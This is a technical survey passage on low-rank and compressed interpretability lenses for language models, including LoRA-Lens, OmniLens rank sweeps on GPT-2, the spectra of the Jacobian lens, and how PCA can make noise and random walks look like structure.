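Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, trained lenses for OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their LoRA-Lens is named after LoRA, a way of fine-tuning models through small low-rank updates. After trying four settings on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they set the update's rank r to d/32, where d is the model's width, so r is 128 for d = 4,096. The update's two factors then have one sixteenth as many parameters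 as a full matrix, a saving of 93.75%, although the paper reports over 95%.

To measure fidelity, they computed the KL divergence between each lens's distribution and the model's final distribution at every layer. They then took the absolute difference between the low-rank lens's KL and the full lens's KL, and averaged it over layers. The average difference was 0.12 for the OLMo models, 0.14 for Gemma and 0.15 for Qwen.

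A small gap means the two lenses are about equally far from the model, but they may not be close to each other. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. One lens gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both lenses have a KL of about 0.02, so the gap is zero, yet their top tokens differ.

Trimigno and colleagues also applied lenses trained on the 27- and 32-billion-parameter base models to the instruction-tuned versions, without retraining the lenses. Belrose and colleagues had already found that full lenses transfer well. On one set of conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna.

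The new test compared transferred lenses with a full lens trained on the instruction-tuned model. The transferred full lenses had gaps of 0.06 to 0.13, and the low-rank ones had gaps of 0.16 to 0.28. Most of the difference probably comes from the rank limit. The low-rank lenses already had gaps of 0.12 to 0.15 on the base models, and adding those to the full lenses' transfer gaps gives 0.18 to 0.28. Transfer therefore doesn't seem to widen the gap more for low-rank lenses than for full ones.

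Trimigno and colleagues then compared the top tokens of the transferred lenses with those of the model. The low-rank and full lenses differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in how often they matched the model's top token, and by 4 to 9 points on a looser top-five measure. They also differed by 0.71 to 1.32 in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the lens's top token. If those figures are in nats, the model typically gave one lens's top token two to four times the probability it gave the other's. Lenses that differ by only a few points in accuracy can therefore differ more in how improbable their wrong tokens are under the model.

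In a final test, the models stopped computing early whenever the low-rank lens's top candidate was far enough ahead of the next one. This happened on about half of the tokens, and the early answer matched the final output over 90% of the time. That agreement rate covers only tokens on which the lens was confident, where limiting its rank is least likely to change its predictions.

### The rank sweep on GPT-2 Small

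Pettyjohn and colleagues compared low-rank lenses directly with full ones. As part of the OmniLens framework, they trained lenses of nine ranks on GPT-2 Small (12 layers, d = 768) and tested them on 131,072 tokens of held-out text. In the table below, the KL columns compare each lens with the model, and the columns to their right compare it with the full lens. Means are over the 12 layers.

| Rank | Parameters | KL, final layer | KL, mean | Same top token, final layer | Same top token, mean | Pearson's ρ, mean | Kendall's τ, mean |
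|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 1.037 | 83.7% | 47.2% | 0.787 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.057 | 0.878 | 85.3% | 53.5% | 0.855 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.055 | 0.799 | 85.9% | 57.0% | 0.885 | 0.262 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 0.053 | 0.755 | 86.8% | 59.9% | 0.903 | 0.295 |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.048 | 0.696 | 87.8% | 65.5% | 0.925 | 0.363 |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.043 | 0.600 | 88.8% | 70.3% | 0.941 | 0.423 |
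| 128 | 33.3% | 0.040 | 0.574 | 90.0% | 74.6% | 0.952 | 0.479 |
| 256 | 66.7% | 0.038 | 0.555 | 90.7% | 77.3% | 0.959 | 0.531 |
| 384 | 100% | 0.036 | 0.539 | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.964 | 0.574 |
| Full | 100% | 0.041 | 0.543 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A rank-64 lens closes 88% of the gap in mean KL between the rank-1 lens and the full lens. Higher ranks add little, so Pettyjohn and colleagues made 64 their default. Their figures are consistent with those for LoRA-Lens. On GPT-2 Small, the d/32 rule would give rank 24, which falls between the lenses of rank 16 and rank 32, whose mean KL gaps are 0.21 and 0.15.

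The low-rank lens matches the full lens much less closely at early layers. At rank 64, the two choose the same top token 89% of the time at the final layer but only 57% of the time at layer 0. Raising the rank from 64 to 384 reduces the mean KL over layers 0 to 3 only from 1.02 to 0.93. The full lens also does worst at layer 0, which is unsurprising because an activation that early contains little beyond the current token, and nearly all the computation behind the model's prediction is still to come.

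### Similar KL, different tokens

At rank 64 the mean KL is 0.600, fairly close to the full lens's 0.543, but the two lenses' top tokens differ about 30% of the time. On average, their top-ten lists share only seven tokens. Kendall's τ, which covers the hundred or so highest-ranked tokens, is 0.42, so the two lenses rank about 29% of pairs in opposite orders. Pearson's ρ is much higher, at 0.94 for rank 64 and 0.79 even for rank 1, because it covers the log-probabilities of all 50,257 tokens, and much of their variation is between plausible tokens and very unlikely ones.

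The rank limit is probably not the only cause of the disagreement. The rank-384 lens has as many parameters as the full lens and predicts the model equally well, but their top tokens still differ about 21% of the time. The rank-384 update is still limited to half of the 768 directions, but this doesn't visibly increase KL, so much of the disagreement seems to come from training, which can produce different translators that predict the model equally well.

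The full lens also varies with the random seed used in training. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained it with three seeds, its final-layer KL ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. The best baseline for the 30% disagreement at rank 64 would be the rate at which two full lenses with different seeds disagree. If that rate were near 20%, the rank limit would account for only about a third of the 30%.

When two lenses have the same KL but different top tokens, neither is more faithful to the model on average. A single top token from an early layer may therefore be an accident of training, which matters if a researcher relies on it. Near-ties are likely to make this worse, because an early-layer lens often gives several tokens similar probabilities, and a small change in the logits is then enough to put another token first.

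### Truncating a full lens or training a small one

You can get a rank-64 lens by reducing a full lens to that rank or by training a new one. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried both at GPT-2 Small's final layer, and also projected the full lens onto 64 random directions.

| Rank-64 lens | KL compared with the full lens |
|---|---|
| Trained at rank 64 | Within 7% |
| Full lens, truncated | 54% higher |
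| Full lens, random projection | More than 10 times as high |

If the full lens's KL is 0.041, truncating the lens to rank 64 raises it by 54%, to about 0.063. A lens trained at rank 4 has a lower KL, 0.057, with a sixteenth as many directions. The KL of the lens trained at rank 64 differs from the full lens's by 7%, which is less than the variation between seeds. Seeds can't explain the 54% increase, because the truncated lens comes from the same training run as the full one.

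Truncation does badly because T − I, the full lens's departure from the identity, is not low-rank. Its best rank-64 approximation keeps only 59% of its energy (squared Frobenius norm), compared with about 27% for a 768 × 768 matrix of pure noise. So T − I has some strong directions, but the discarded part still has 64% of the whole matrix's Frobenius norm.

The lens trained at rank 64 must be at least as far from the full lens as the truncated lens is, because truncation gives the closest possible rank-64 update. Yet the trained lens predicts the model's output almost as well as the full lens does. Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute this to the two conditions noted earlier: a lens's errors matter only on activations that occur, and only if normalisation and unembedding don't remove them.

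The earlier formula for how logit changes δᵥ affect the KL divergence makes the second condition precise. When the changes are small, it becomes

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵥδᵥ² − (Σ pᵥδᵥ)²]

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability pᵥ before the change. Adding 5 to every logit has no effect, because the variance is zero, and changing only the logits of very improbable tokens has almost no effect. GPT-2's final normalisation also removes anything that a translator adds equally to all 768 numbers in the vector, because it begins by subtracting their average.

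The Frobenius norm includes all these invisible changes in full, as well as changes along directions that activations rarely take. A full lens can accumulate large components of this kind during training. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, so nothing in the training loss would have removed them. Such components would add to the energy of T − I and raise its rank.

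Truncation can keep such components and discard useful ones. Low-rank training selects directions by their effect on the KL and can adjust the offset vector at the same time. The covariance-weighted truncation described earlier might recover some of what plain truncation loses, since it accounts for the activations, but it ignores the unembedding. The Jacobian lens can't be retrained at low rank because it is a measured average, which a researcher can only compress afterwards.

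### Larger models

Direct comparisons between low-rank and full lenses become rare as models grow. LoRA-Lens compares them on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and OmniLens on models with up to 8 billion. For the 482 OmniLens lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the optimizer's working data alone would need 388 GB of memory with full translators, compared with 6.1 GB at rank 64.

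The 8-billion-parameter comparisons also change both the rank and the training loss. The full lens was trained on the KL over the whole vocabulary, while the rank-64 lenses were trained on substitutes that take less compute. One substitute compares only the model's most probable tokens, and the other adds a random sample of the rest. On GPT-2 Small, limiting the rank to 64 raised the mean KL from 0.543 to 0.600. Switching the rank-64 lens to the first substitute raised it from 0.600 to 0.903, and switching to the second raised it from 0.600 to 0.649. The training loss can therefore matter more than the rank, so we can't attribute differences at 8 billion parameters to the rank alone.

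One test was detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a prompt to hijack the model. The detector looks for unusual sequences of predictions from layer to layer. Over ten tasks on the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-64 lens with the sampled loss averaged an AUROC of 0.893, and the full lens averaged 0.898. But the logit lens, whose update has rank zero, scored 0.920, so the test gives little information about how much rank a lens needs. At 70 billion parameters, the rank-64 lens scored higher than the logit lens, 0.889 to 0.862.

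Another test ranked attention heads by the number of toxic words among the top 50 tokens that the lens decoded from each head. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the full lens and two kinds of rank-64 lens on the 8-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. All nine lenses ranked the same head first, but the rest of the ranking was less stable. Over all heads, the rank correlation between the full lens and the rank-64 lens trained with the sampled loss was only 0.26, and their total counts of toxic tokens were 62,121 and 9,395, respectively. Some of the disagreement arose because the full lens used a translator trained for a slightly different point in the layer. Most heads also contain little toxic signal, so their order is largely noise.

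Prediction depth, a finer measurement, depends even more on the choice of lens. It is the layer after which a lens's top token stops changing. On GPT-2 Small, the low-rank and full lenses gave prediction depths within one layer of each other for 69% to 77% of examples. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this fell to between 31% and 38%, and the full lens's prediction depth was four to five layers earlier on average.

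Retraining the full lens with a different seed can also change its results. One experiment used the lens to choose the layer at which adding a missing fact would help the model most. The full lens gave layers 22, 24 and 31 with its three seeds, while the rank-64 lens with the sampled loss always gave layer 18 or 19. When a low-rank lens gives a different result from a particular full lens, the difference may therefore be no larger than the difference between two full lenses trained with different seeds.

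### Are full lenses low-rank?

Trimigno and colleagues give a different reason for limiting the rank. They analysed the spectra of full tuned lenses on four OLMo models and concluded that the lenses already work in a "highly compressed subspace". Their main evidence is that the effective rank averages less than 3% of the model's width. But the same figure shows that the participation ratio averages near half the width, and these two results are incompatible under the standard definitions.

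The paper cites sources for its definitions but doesn't write out the formulas. For effective rank it cites *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007), which uses the definition given earlier, with unsquared singular values. Researchers usually compute the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, as in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, so for a lens they might use either the singular values or their squares.

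As noted earlier, the participation ratio of a spectrum can't exceed its effective rank. Rényi entropy shows why. For fractions pₖ that add up to 1, the Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = ln(Σ pₖ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, so exp(H₁) is the effective rank. At α = 2, exp(H₂) = 1/Σpₖ², which is the participation ratio. Rényi entropy never increases with α, a fact that *Engineering random spin models with atoms in a high-finesse cavity* uses for a problem in atomic physics. With the pₖ themselves as weights, H₁ is the average of −ln pₖ and H₂ is −ln of the average of pₖ, so H₁ ≥ H₂ by Jensen's inequality.

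The participation ratio can't exceed the effective rank at any layer, so averaging both over layers can't reverse their order. An effective rank of 3% would limit the participation ratio to 3%, and a participation ratio of 50% would require an effective rank of at least 50%. Using squared singular values for the participation ratio would only lower it.

Different ways of measuring rank could have produced the two figures, though this is only a guess. For example, a 4,096-dimensional translator could have one singular value of 66 and 4,095 singular values of 1. The participation ratio of its singular values would be 50% of the width, while the effective rank of their squares would be 2.7%. The effective rank by Roy and Vetterli's definition, which uses unsquared values, would be 95%. Such a translator is plausible because a full translator is the identity matrix, whose singular values are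 all 1, plus whatever training has added.

Trimigno and colleagues' third piece of evidence is that most of the energy lies in the top half of the components. This is true of almost any matrix, and even a square matrix of pure noise has about 89% of its energy there.

The OmniLens measurement is also evidence against full lenses being low-rank. If the top 64 of 768 directions hold only 59% of the energy, the effective rank must be at least 108, or 14% of the width. (The minimum occurs when about 108 singular values are equal and the rest are zero.) The two studies used different models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the participation ratio in one and the energy share in the other both suggest that full lenses use many directions. The GPT-2 experiment showed that training finds a good low-rank lens even when the full one is far from low-rank, so LoRA-Lens can still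 work.

### Low rank in the model's predictions

The predictions that lenses try to reproduce give a better reason to expect low-rank readouts to work. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices from models' logits alone. Each row is a piece of text, called a history, and each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with one token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the history and then the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They used up to 10,000 histories and up to 10,000 futures, and kept 50 likely tokens for each future.

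Apart from the largest, the singular values roughly follow a power law:

σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α)

For OLMo-7b, α is about 0.536, slightly above ½. When α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough to reach any chosen relative error, however large the matrix becomes, but when α is below ½, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

OLMo-7b is only just above the boundary, so its logit matrix is low-rank in a weak sense. In a very large matrix, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation shrinks as r^(½ − α), or r^(−0.036), so doubling the rank reduces the error by only about 2.5%. Low-rank approximation works better at the sizes tested. With 10,000 rows and this rate of decay, the top 500 directions would hold about three quarters of the energy.

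The logits for a single next token are the unembedding matrix times an activation of d numbers, so the architecture limits a matrix of next-token logits to rank at most about d. Golowich and colleagues show that this limit does not extend to longer futures. Suppose d is 1, so that the model's logits are always a multiple of one fixed vector. The multiplier could still be any number for each combination of history and future, and a table of arbitrary numbers can have full rank.

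The structure also depends on training. For an untrained copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, α was about 0.374, which is below the boundary, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training. When Golowich and colleagues replaced the real futures with randomly shuffled tokens, the leading subspace of histories stayed largely the same. This subspace also overlapped substantially between different trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. These results suggest that the structure is not an artifact of one set of texts or one architecture.

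They also used the structure to generate text. They wrote a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories, then continued the prompt using only the model's logits on those histories. The continuations were mostly coherent, and their token distributions were closer to the model's than those of several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method still beat the baselines when the other histories were shuffled nonsense.

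*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops an idealised version in which every such matrix has rank at most d. The model's predictions after any history are then a weighted sum of its predictions after d basis histories. Such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network that keeps d numbers as its state and updates them with a linear map that depends on the latest token.

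Real models fit this description only approximately, and a logit matrix covers many texts and futures, while a lens reads one activation at a time. The result therefore doesn't determine the rank a lens needs, though it makes it plausible that a low-rank readout reflects something the model has learned. The slow decay also suggests there may be no natural cutoff, and none appeared in the GPT-2 sweep, where mean KL was still falling at rank 384.

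## Does the Jacobian lens survive compression?

The Jacobian lens has no training loss, so a smaller version must come from compressing the finished matrix J. Because J is an average of measured sensitivities, nothing in its construction favors low rank.

KL divergence from the model's output is also a poor test of a compressed J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the J-lens with the tuned lens and the logit lens on Claude. The J-lens matched the model's next-token distribution less closely than the tuned lens did and, through most of the network, less closely than the logit lens. But it was the best of the three at showing intermediate concepts, such as an unstated step in a chain of reasoning. A compressed J-lens could therefore match the model's output more closely while losing the concepts people use it to find.

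### How averaging changes the rank

An average of low-rank matrices can have full rank. For example, suppose an activation has d numbers, and the i-th of d matrices keeps the i-th number and sets the rest to zero. Each matrix has rank 1, but their average is the identity matrix divided by d, which has rank d and scales every direction equally.

Ostrow and colleagues give a more realistic example. All their matrices have the same steeply falling singular values and the same set of directions, but each matrix pairs them in a random order. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of the average all converge to the same number. If each singular value is half the one before, every individual matrix has an effective rank of about 4, while the effective rank of the average approaches d.

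Averaging can also lower the rank. In another of their examples, each matrix has the form

K = s(e₁e₁ᵀ ± e₂e₂ᵀ)

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions and the two signs are equally common. Each matrix has rank 2, but the e₂ terms cancel and the average has rank 1.

A transformer's residual stream is another reason to expect full rank. It carries a change in an activation directly to the final layer at the same position, so the Jacobian for a position's effect on itself is the identity plus the effects of the layers in between. Averaging over prompts doesn't weaken the identity term, because it is the same for every prompt.

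### Single inputs and the average

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that Jacobians computed for one input at a time had extremely low rank. Golden froze the model's nonlinear parts (the normalisation, the attention weights and the gates in the feed-forward layers) at their values for one sequence. The resulting system is linear, and its matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a few singular directions dominated these matrices, and many of those directions decoded to words related to the prediction.

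These "detached" Jacobians differ from the ones the J-lens averages because they start from the input embeddings instead of a middle layer and ignore how a change in an activation would alter the attention weights and gates. Golden also measures dimension by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank can be low even when a matrix has many small nonzero singular values. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.4, although its ordinary rank is 4,096.

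A forum post reports a very different result for the averaged lens on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Capturing 90% of J's spectral variance took 562 to 858 directions, depending on the layer. The author concluded that J is essentially full-rank on this model, with little room to compress it.

If spectral variance means the squared singular values, as it usually does, these figures are higher than those for a random matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of independent random numbers needs about 522 directions to capture 90% of its spectral variance, and one with equal singular values needs 922. J lies between the two, probably because of the residual path.

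The post also reports that J's dominant directions have about ten times the gain of the residual path. As a rough model, suppose that k directions have a singular value of 10 and the rest have a singular value of 1. Reaching 90% of the energy then takes about 860 directions if k is 6 and about 565 if k is 36, which is close to the measured range. So J could consist of a few dozen strong directions plus a near-multiple of the identity. It would then be low-rank in the same sense as a rank-64 tuned lens, and the matrix to truncate would be J − cI, with c chosen to remove the near-identity part. Computing the singular values of J − cI would test this.

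### How much of the tail is noise?

A finite number of prompts gives only an estimate of J. Even if the true average J* had low rank, estimation errors would fill the remaining dimensions. Two lenses fitted to separate halves of the prompts can be written as

J_A = J* + E_A  
J_B = J* + E_B

where E_A and E_B are the errors. Subtracting one lens from the other removes J* and leaves only noise.

The GPT-2 Medium post used this split-half difference as a noise floor. The estimation error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, and the post treated about 100 prompts as enough. But layer 4 had about four times the relative error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

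This doesn't settle where the tail comes from, because the tail holds only 10% of the energy. If the error is 10% of J* in Frobenius norm, noise accounts for about 1% of J's energy and can't explain much of the tail. If the error is 30%, noise accounts for about 8% and could explain a large part of the tail.

A more direct test compares the singular values of two matrices:

J = (J_A + J_B)/2  
D = (J_A − J_B)/2

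The noise in J is (E_A + E_B)/2, and D is (E_A − E_B)/2. If the halves are independent and equally large, and there are enough prompts for the errors to be roughly Gaussian, the two have the same distribution. The singular values of D then show what those of J would look like if J* were zero.

Suppose J* is the identity in 1,024 dimensions and evenly spread noise adds a relative error of 10%. The singular values of D run from 0 to about 0.2, while those of J all stay near 1, so the tail of J's spectrum comes mostly from J*. If J* instead had rank 30, the singular values of J after about the 30th would nearly follow those of D. The ratio ‖D‖_F²/‖J‖_F² estimates how much of J's energy is noise.

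The two halves need to come from different documents, since positions in the same text are related. A singular value of J below the largest one in D may still reflect real structure that is too weak to separate from the noise. Errors common to both halves, such as those caused by unusual activations at the start of every prompt, cancel in D and so will look like real structure.

A few positions may also contribute much more to the average than the others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the energy of the Jacobian for each pair of source and output positions in Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of the pairs held most of it. The average therefore has fewer effective samples than pairs. When they kept only the 10% or 20% of pairs with the most energy, their score for recovering intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to about 22. Keeping only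 1% lowered it to 16.5. This suggests that much of what goes into the average is unnecessary, although the filter removes samples and does not limit rank.

Other tests of sample size mostly concern the strong directions. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens fitted to as few as 10 prompts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, and more prompts helped modestly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted the lens to between 1 and 1,000 prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. It compared layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the patterns of similarities within two sets of vectors match. The pattern across layers with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000. But the standard linear form of CKA weights each direction by its squared singular value, so noise in the weak directions would hardly affect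 the result.

### What the strongest directions have in common

Ostrow and colleagues worked out what makes a direction strong in J. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, which is the number of tokens between the source and the output. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average length of Kv, so it measures how strongly the output responds to a change along v. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of this response that remains after averaging over lags. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of the lag-averaged response that remains after also averaging over contexts.

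The top singular direction maximises this product, and each later one maximises it among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A direction with a magnitude of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.2 gets the same weight as one with a magnitude of 1 and a response that never varies.

Truncating J would therefore keep effects that are large, steady from token to token and similar across contexts, probably including the topic of a document. Information that changes with every word, such as the type of word, has low lag coherence. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" changes how the model processes later information, which lowers context coherence. Averaging has already weakened both kinds of effect, and truncation may remove the rest. It would also discard small effects, even perfectly consistent ones.

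Ostrow and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier about activation variance (their Corollary 2.1) with the two-direction example above, except that the sign also alternates from one lag to the next. The average is still s·e₁e₁ᵀ, so the lens selects e₁. If the activations have variance β along e₁ and 1 along e₂, the selected direction explains β/(1 + β) of the activation variance, which is about 1% when β is 0.01 and 99% when β is 100. J is the same in both cases, so plain truncation can't account for the difference, but covariance-weighted truncation can.

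The cancellation depends on averaging J itself. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) averages JᵀJ instead, to measure how different two images look to a person. Squared responses can't cancel, and in the two-direction example the average of KᵀK gives both directions equal weight. In an early layer of the image encoder DINOv2-S, 64 of 384 directions held 76.5% of the total, and new fits recovered almost the same subspace, with an overlap of 0.962. Image differences measured along those 64 directions had a correlation of 0.850 with human scores, versus 0.784 for all 384 directions weighted equally. But JᵀJ records only how much the output changes, not in which direction, so it can't replace J in a lens that produces token scores.

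Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors for the top 50 directions at the middle layer of four language models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters. On new text, all three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. The decline was much steeper in Qwen3-14B, the largest model, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest that larger models may confine coherent directions to a lower-rank subspace. However, one large model is weak evidence for a trend with size. The measurements also cover only about 1% of that model's 5,120 directions.

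### Two experiments on GPT-2

Each token's J-lens vector is, as noted earlier, a mixture of J's singular input directions. For a token with unembedding vector w, the mixture is

Jᵀw = σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + …

Truncation therefore removes most of the vector if w lies mainly along weak output directions.

In the forum post's experiments on GPT-2 Medium, the dominant directions gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation and too little to content. Truncation would probably make this worse. The post's remedy does the opposite of truncation by replacing J with J + λI, which gives the residual path more weight. The raw J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens did, but its score improved at every layer as λ grew. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

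Some of that improvement is automatic, because J + λI approaches a multiple of the identity as λ grows. The final normalisation removes the scale factor, leaving the logit lens. Only the gain beyond the logit lens's score shows that J added something useful. This evidence comes from one small model and one metric, and some results use as few as 32 samples.

A second forum post shows how a compressed J-lens can appear to improve while becoming useless. The post compares how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, where the two practically tied at the remaining layer. Increasing the number of fitting sequences from 30 to 150 on GPT-2 Small made almost no difference.

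The author then set all but the largest 1% of J's entries to zero. The resulting lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers in GPT-2 Small. But its top five tokens were always filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries traced back to two dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have abnormally large activations. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always ranks them highly can score well without reading anything specific from the activation.

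Truncating to the largest singular directions is different from keeping the largest entries, but both select by size, so truncation could fail in the same way if a few outlier dimensions dominate J. Counting how many different tokens reach the top would reveal this failure, which an average rank would miss.

The choice of positions mattered more than the number of prompts. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still lost the comparison at every layer. A spectrum computed with the early positions included might therefore mostly reflect the start of a text.

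Both posts concern small models, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, which is also consistent with the results on Claude. The second post's other main result is harder to discount. The J-lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though its average includes effects on later positions. Neither post tests whether the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts, which is where it did best on Claude.

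### Larger models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the clearest measurement on a large model, though that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is closed. The paper reports how many dimensions capture a given share of the variance across the model's J-lens vectors. In roughly the first third of the layers, the vectors occupy a small subspace. They then spread out to span most of the residual stream, and the dimension rises again near the end as J approaches the identity. The J-lens is therefore closest to low-rank in the early layers, where its output is mostly uninterpretable, and is high-dimensional in the layers where it is useful.

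The paper also finds that only about 25 J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time. This sparsity does not imply low rank. If every activation lies along one of three perpendicular directions, a lens needs rank 3 to read them all, even though each activation uses only one direction. Similarly, different texts activate different sets of about 25 vectors, which together can span the whole space.

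The apparent rank also depends on where in the model the effect is measured. Another forum post examined Gemma-4-31B, whose final normalisation shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others. When the author measured changes in the final activation, a few directions accounted for nearly all of J's variance. Those directions mattered little once the author included the normalisation weights, and adding them to activations barely changed the model's output. Truncating J without those weights could therefore keep directions that the final normalisation almost removes.

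Anyone can now repeat these measurements on other large models. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page lets people apply the lens to more than ten open models in a browser, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matrices for models including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-122B. One fitted matrix per layer is enough to compute a spectrum, but a noise baseline requires two lenses fitted to separate prompts. Without that baseline, a long tail in a large model's spectrum would be as hard to interpret as the one in GPT-2 Medium.

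Some public lenses also contain noise from sketching. *jspace-lenses* provides a lens for Qwen2.5-7B that was estimated using 32 random projections for each of 1,000 prompts. If each prompt gets new projections, the estimate uses 32,000 in total. Since the model has 3,584 dimensions, the standard variance formula then gives a squared relative error of at least 3,584/32,000, or about 11%, not counting variation between prompts. This error has about as much energy as the whole tail in the GPT-2 Medium measurement.

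Reducing J's rank would save little computation when the lens scores the full vocabulary. On GPT-2 Medium, multiplying by J adds only about 2% to the computation in the unembedding step. Restricting the vocabulary saves far more. A researcher can compute the J-lens vectors for 1,000 chosen tokens in advance and take their dot products with each activation. Doing this at five layers takes less than 2% of the model's own computation, while a full-vocabulary readout at a single layer takes about 17%. The scores for the chosen tokens match the full lens's scores before normalisation, whatever the rank of J.

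## How does compression create patterns the model does not contain?

Every method of limiting rank keeps the directions that score highest on some measure, usually variance or predictive accuracy. Noise, gradual change, outliers and text format can all produce high-scoring directions. These directions may be a small part of a readout with thousands of directions, but they can be all that remains in a readout with two or ten. A tight rank limit can also merge two real features into one.

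### Sorted noise

Suppose that 1,024 activations are pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The true spectrum is flat, but the 1,024 nonzero sample eigenvalues range from about 1 to 9, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. PCA sorts them from largest to smallest, so their plot falls smoothly, as if a few directions mattered more than the rest.

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated 3,000 points in 30,000 dimensions. When the points were almost independent, every component should in theory have had the same average variance. The measured variances still fell from the first component to the last, because PCA sorts components by variance.

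In the example with 1,024 activations, the leading 64 components hold about 13% of the variance in the sample but only 1.6% of the variance in new data. With all 1,024 components, the share in the sample reaches 100% while the share in new data is 25%, so raising the rank doesn't reveal the problem.

An analyst can also easily find a name for a component that is only noise. The usual method is to look for something the highest-scoring texts have in common. With 100 texts, the correlation between a noise component and one unrelated property is typically about 0.1. If the analyst considers 1,000 unrelated properties, the strongest correlation is typically about 0.34, which the analyst could mistake for evidence of a weakly represented concept.

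A falling spectrum is better evidence of structure when its top values exceed the noise edge and the same directions appear in new data. Ettori and colleagues found that language models' spectra differ more from the Marchenko–Pastur baseline when the output is factual than when the model hallucinates. This suggests that at least some of the structure in those spectra does not come from sorting noise.

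### Random walks that look like curves

A random walk adds an independent random step to its current position each time:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

It has no destination, yet PCA makes it look purposeful. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that for a long walk in a very large number of dimensions, the k-th component's share of the variance is

ρₖ = 6/(π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first 12 components hold about 95%.

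The proof relies on the fact that independent steps in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of two positions then depends only on how many steps they share, so the randomness drops out. What remains is a fixed matrix whose eigenvectors are cosine waves. At step t of n, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

With θ = πt/n, the first component follows cos θ and the second follows ½ cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the formula very closely.

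Vaintrob's blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows the curve emerging as the number of dimensions grows. A five-dimensional walk looks like a scribble, but a 500-dimensional one sweeps cleanly from one side of the plot to the other. The curve is easy to misread as one property developing steadily while another peaks halfway and then returns to its starting level. Vaintrob had seen people interpret plots of activations across layers this way, and had made a similar mistake with random samples of a network's weights. The samples traced a strange shape, and Vaintrob first attributed it to a hidden bias in the sampling method.

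This artifact could easily appear in activations across layers, because the residual stream is a running sum of updates. If each layer added a vector of the same length in a random direction, the exact version of the formula would still give 61% and 15% of the variance for the first two components of a 32-point path. A plot of one token's path through a 32-layer model could therefore show a clean arc even if the updates were unrelated.

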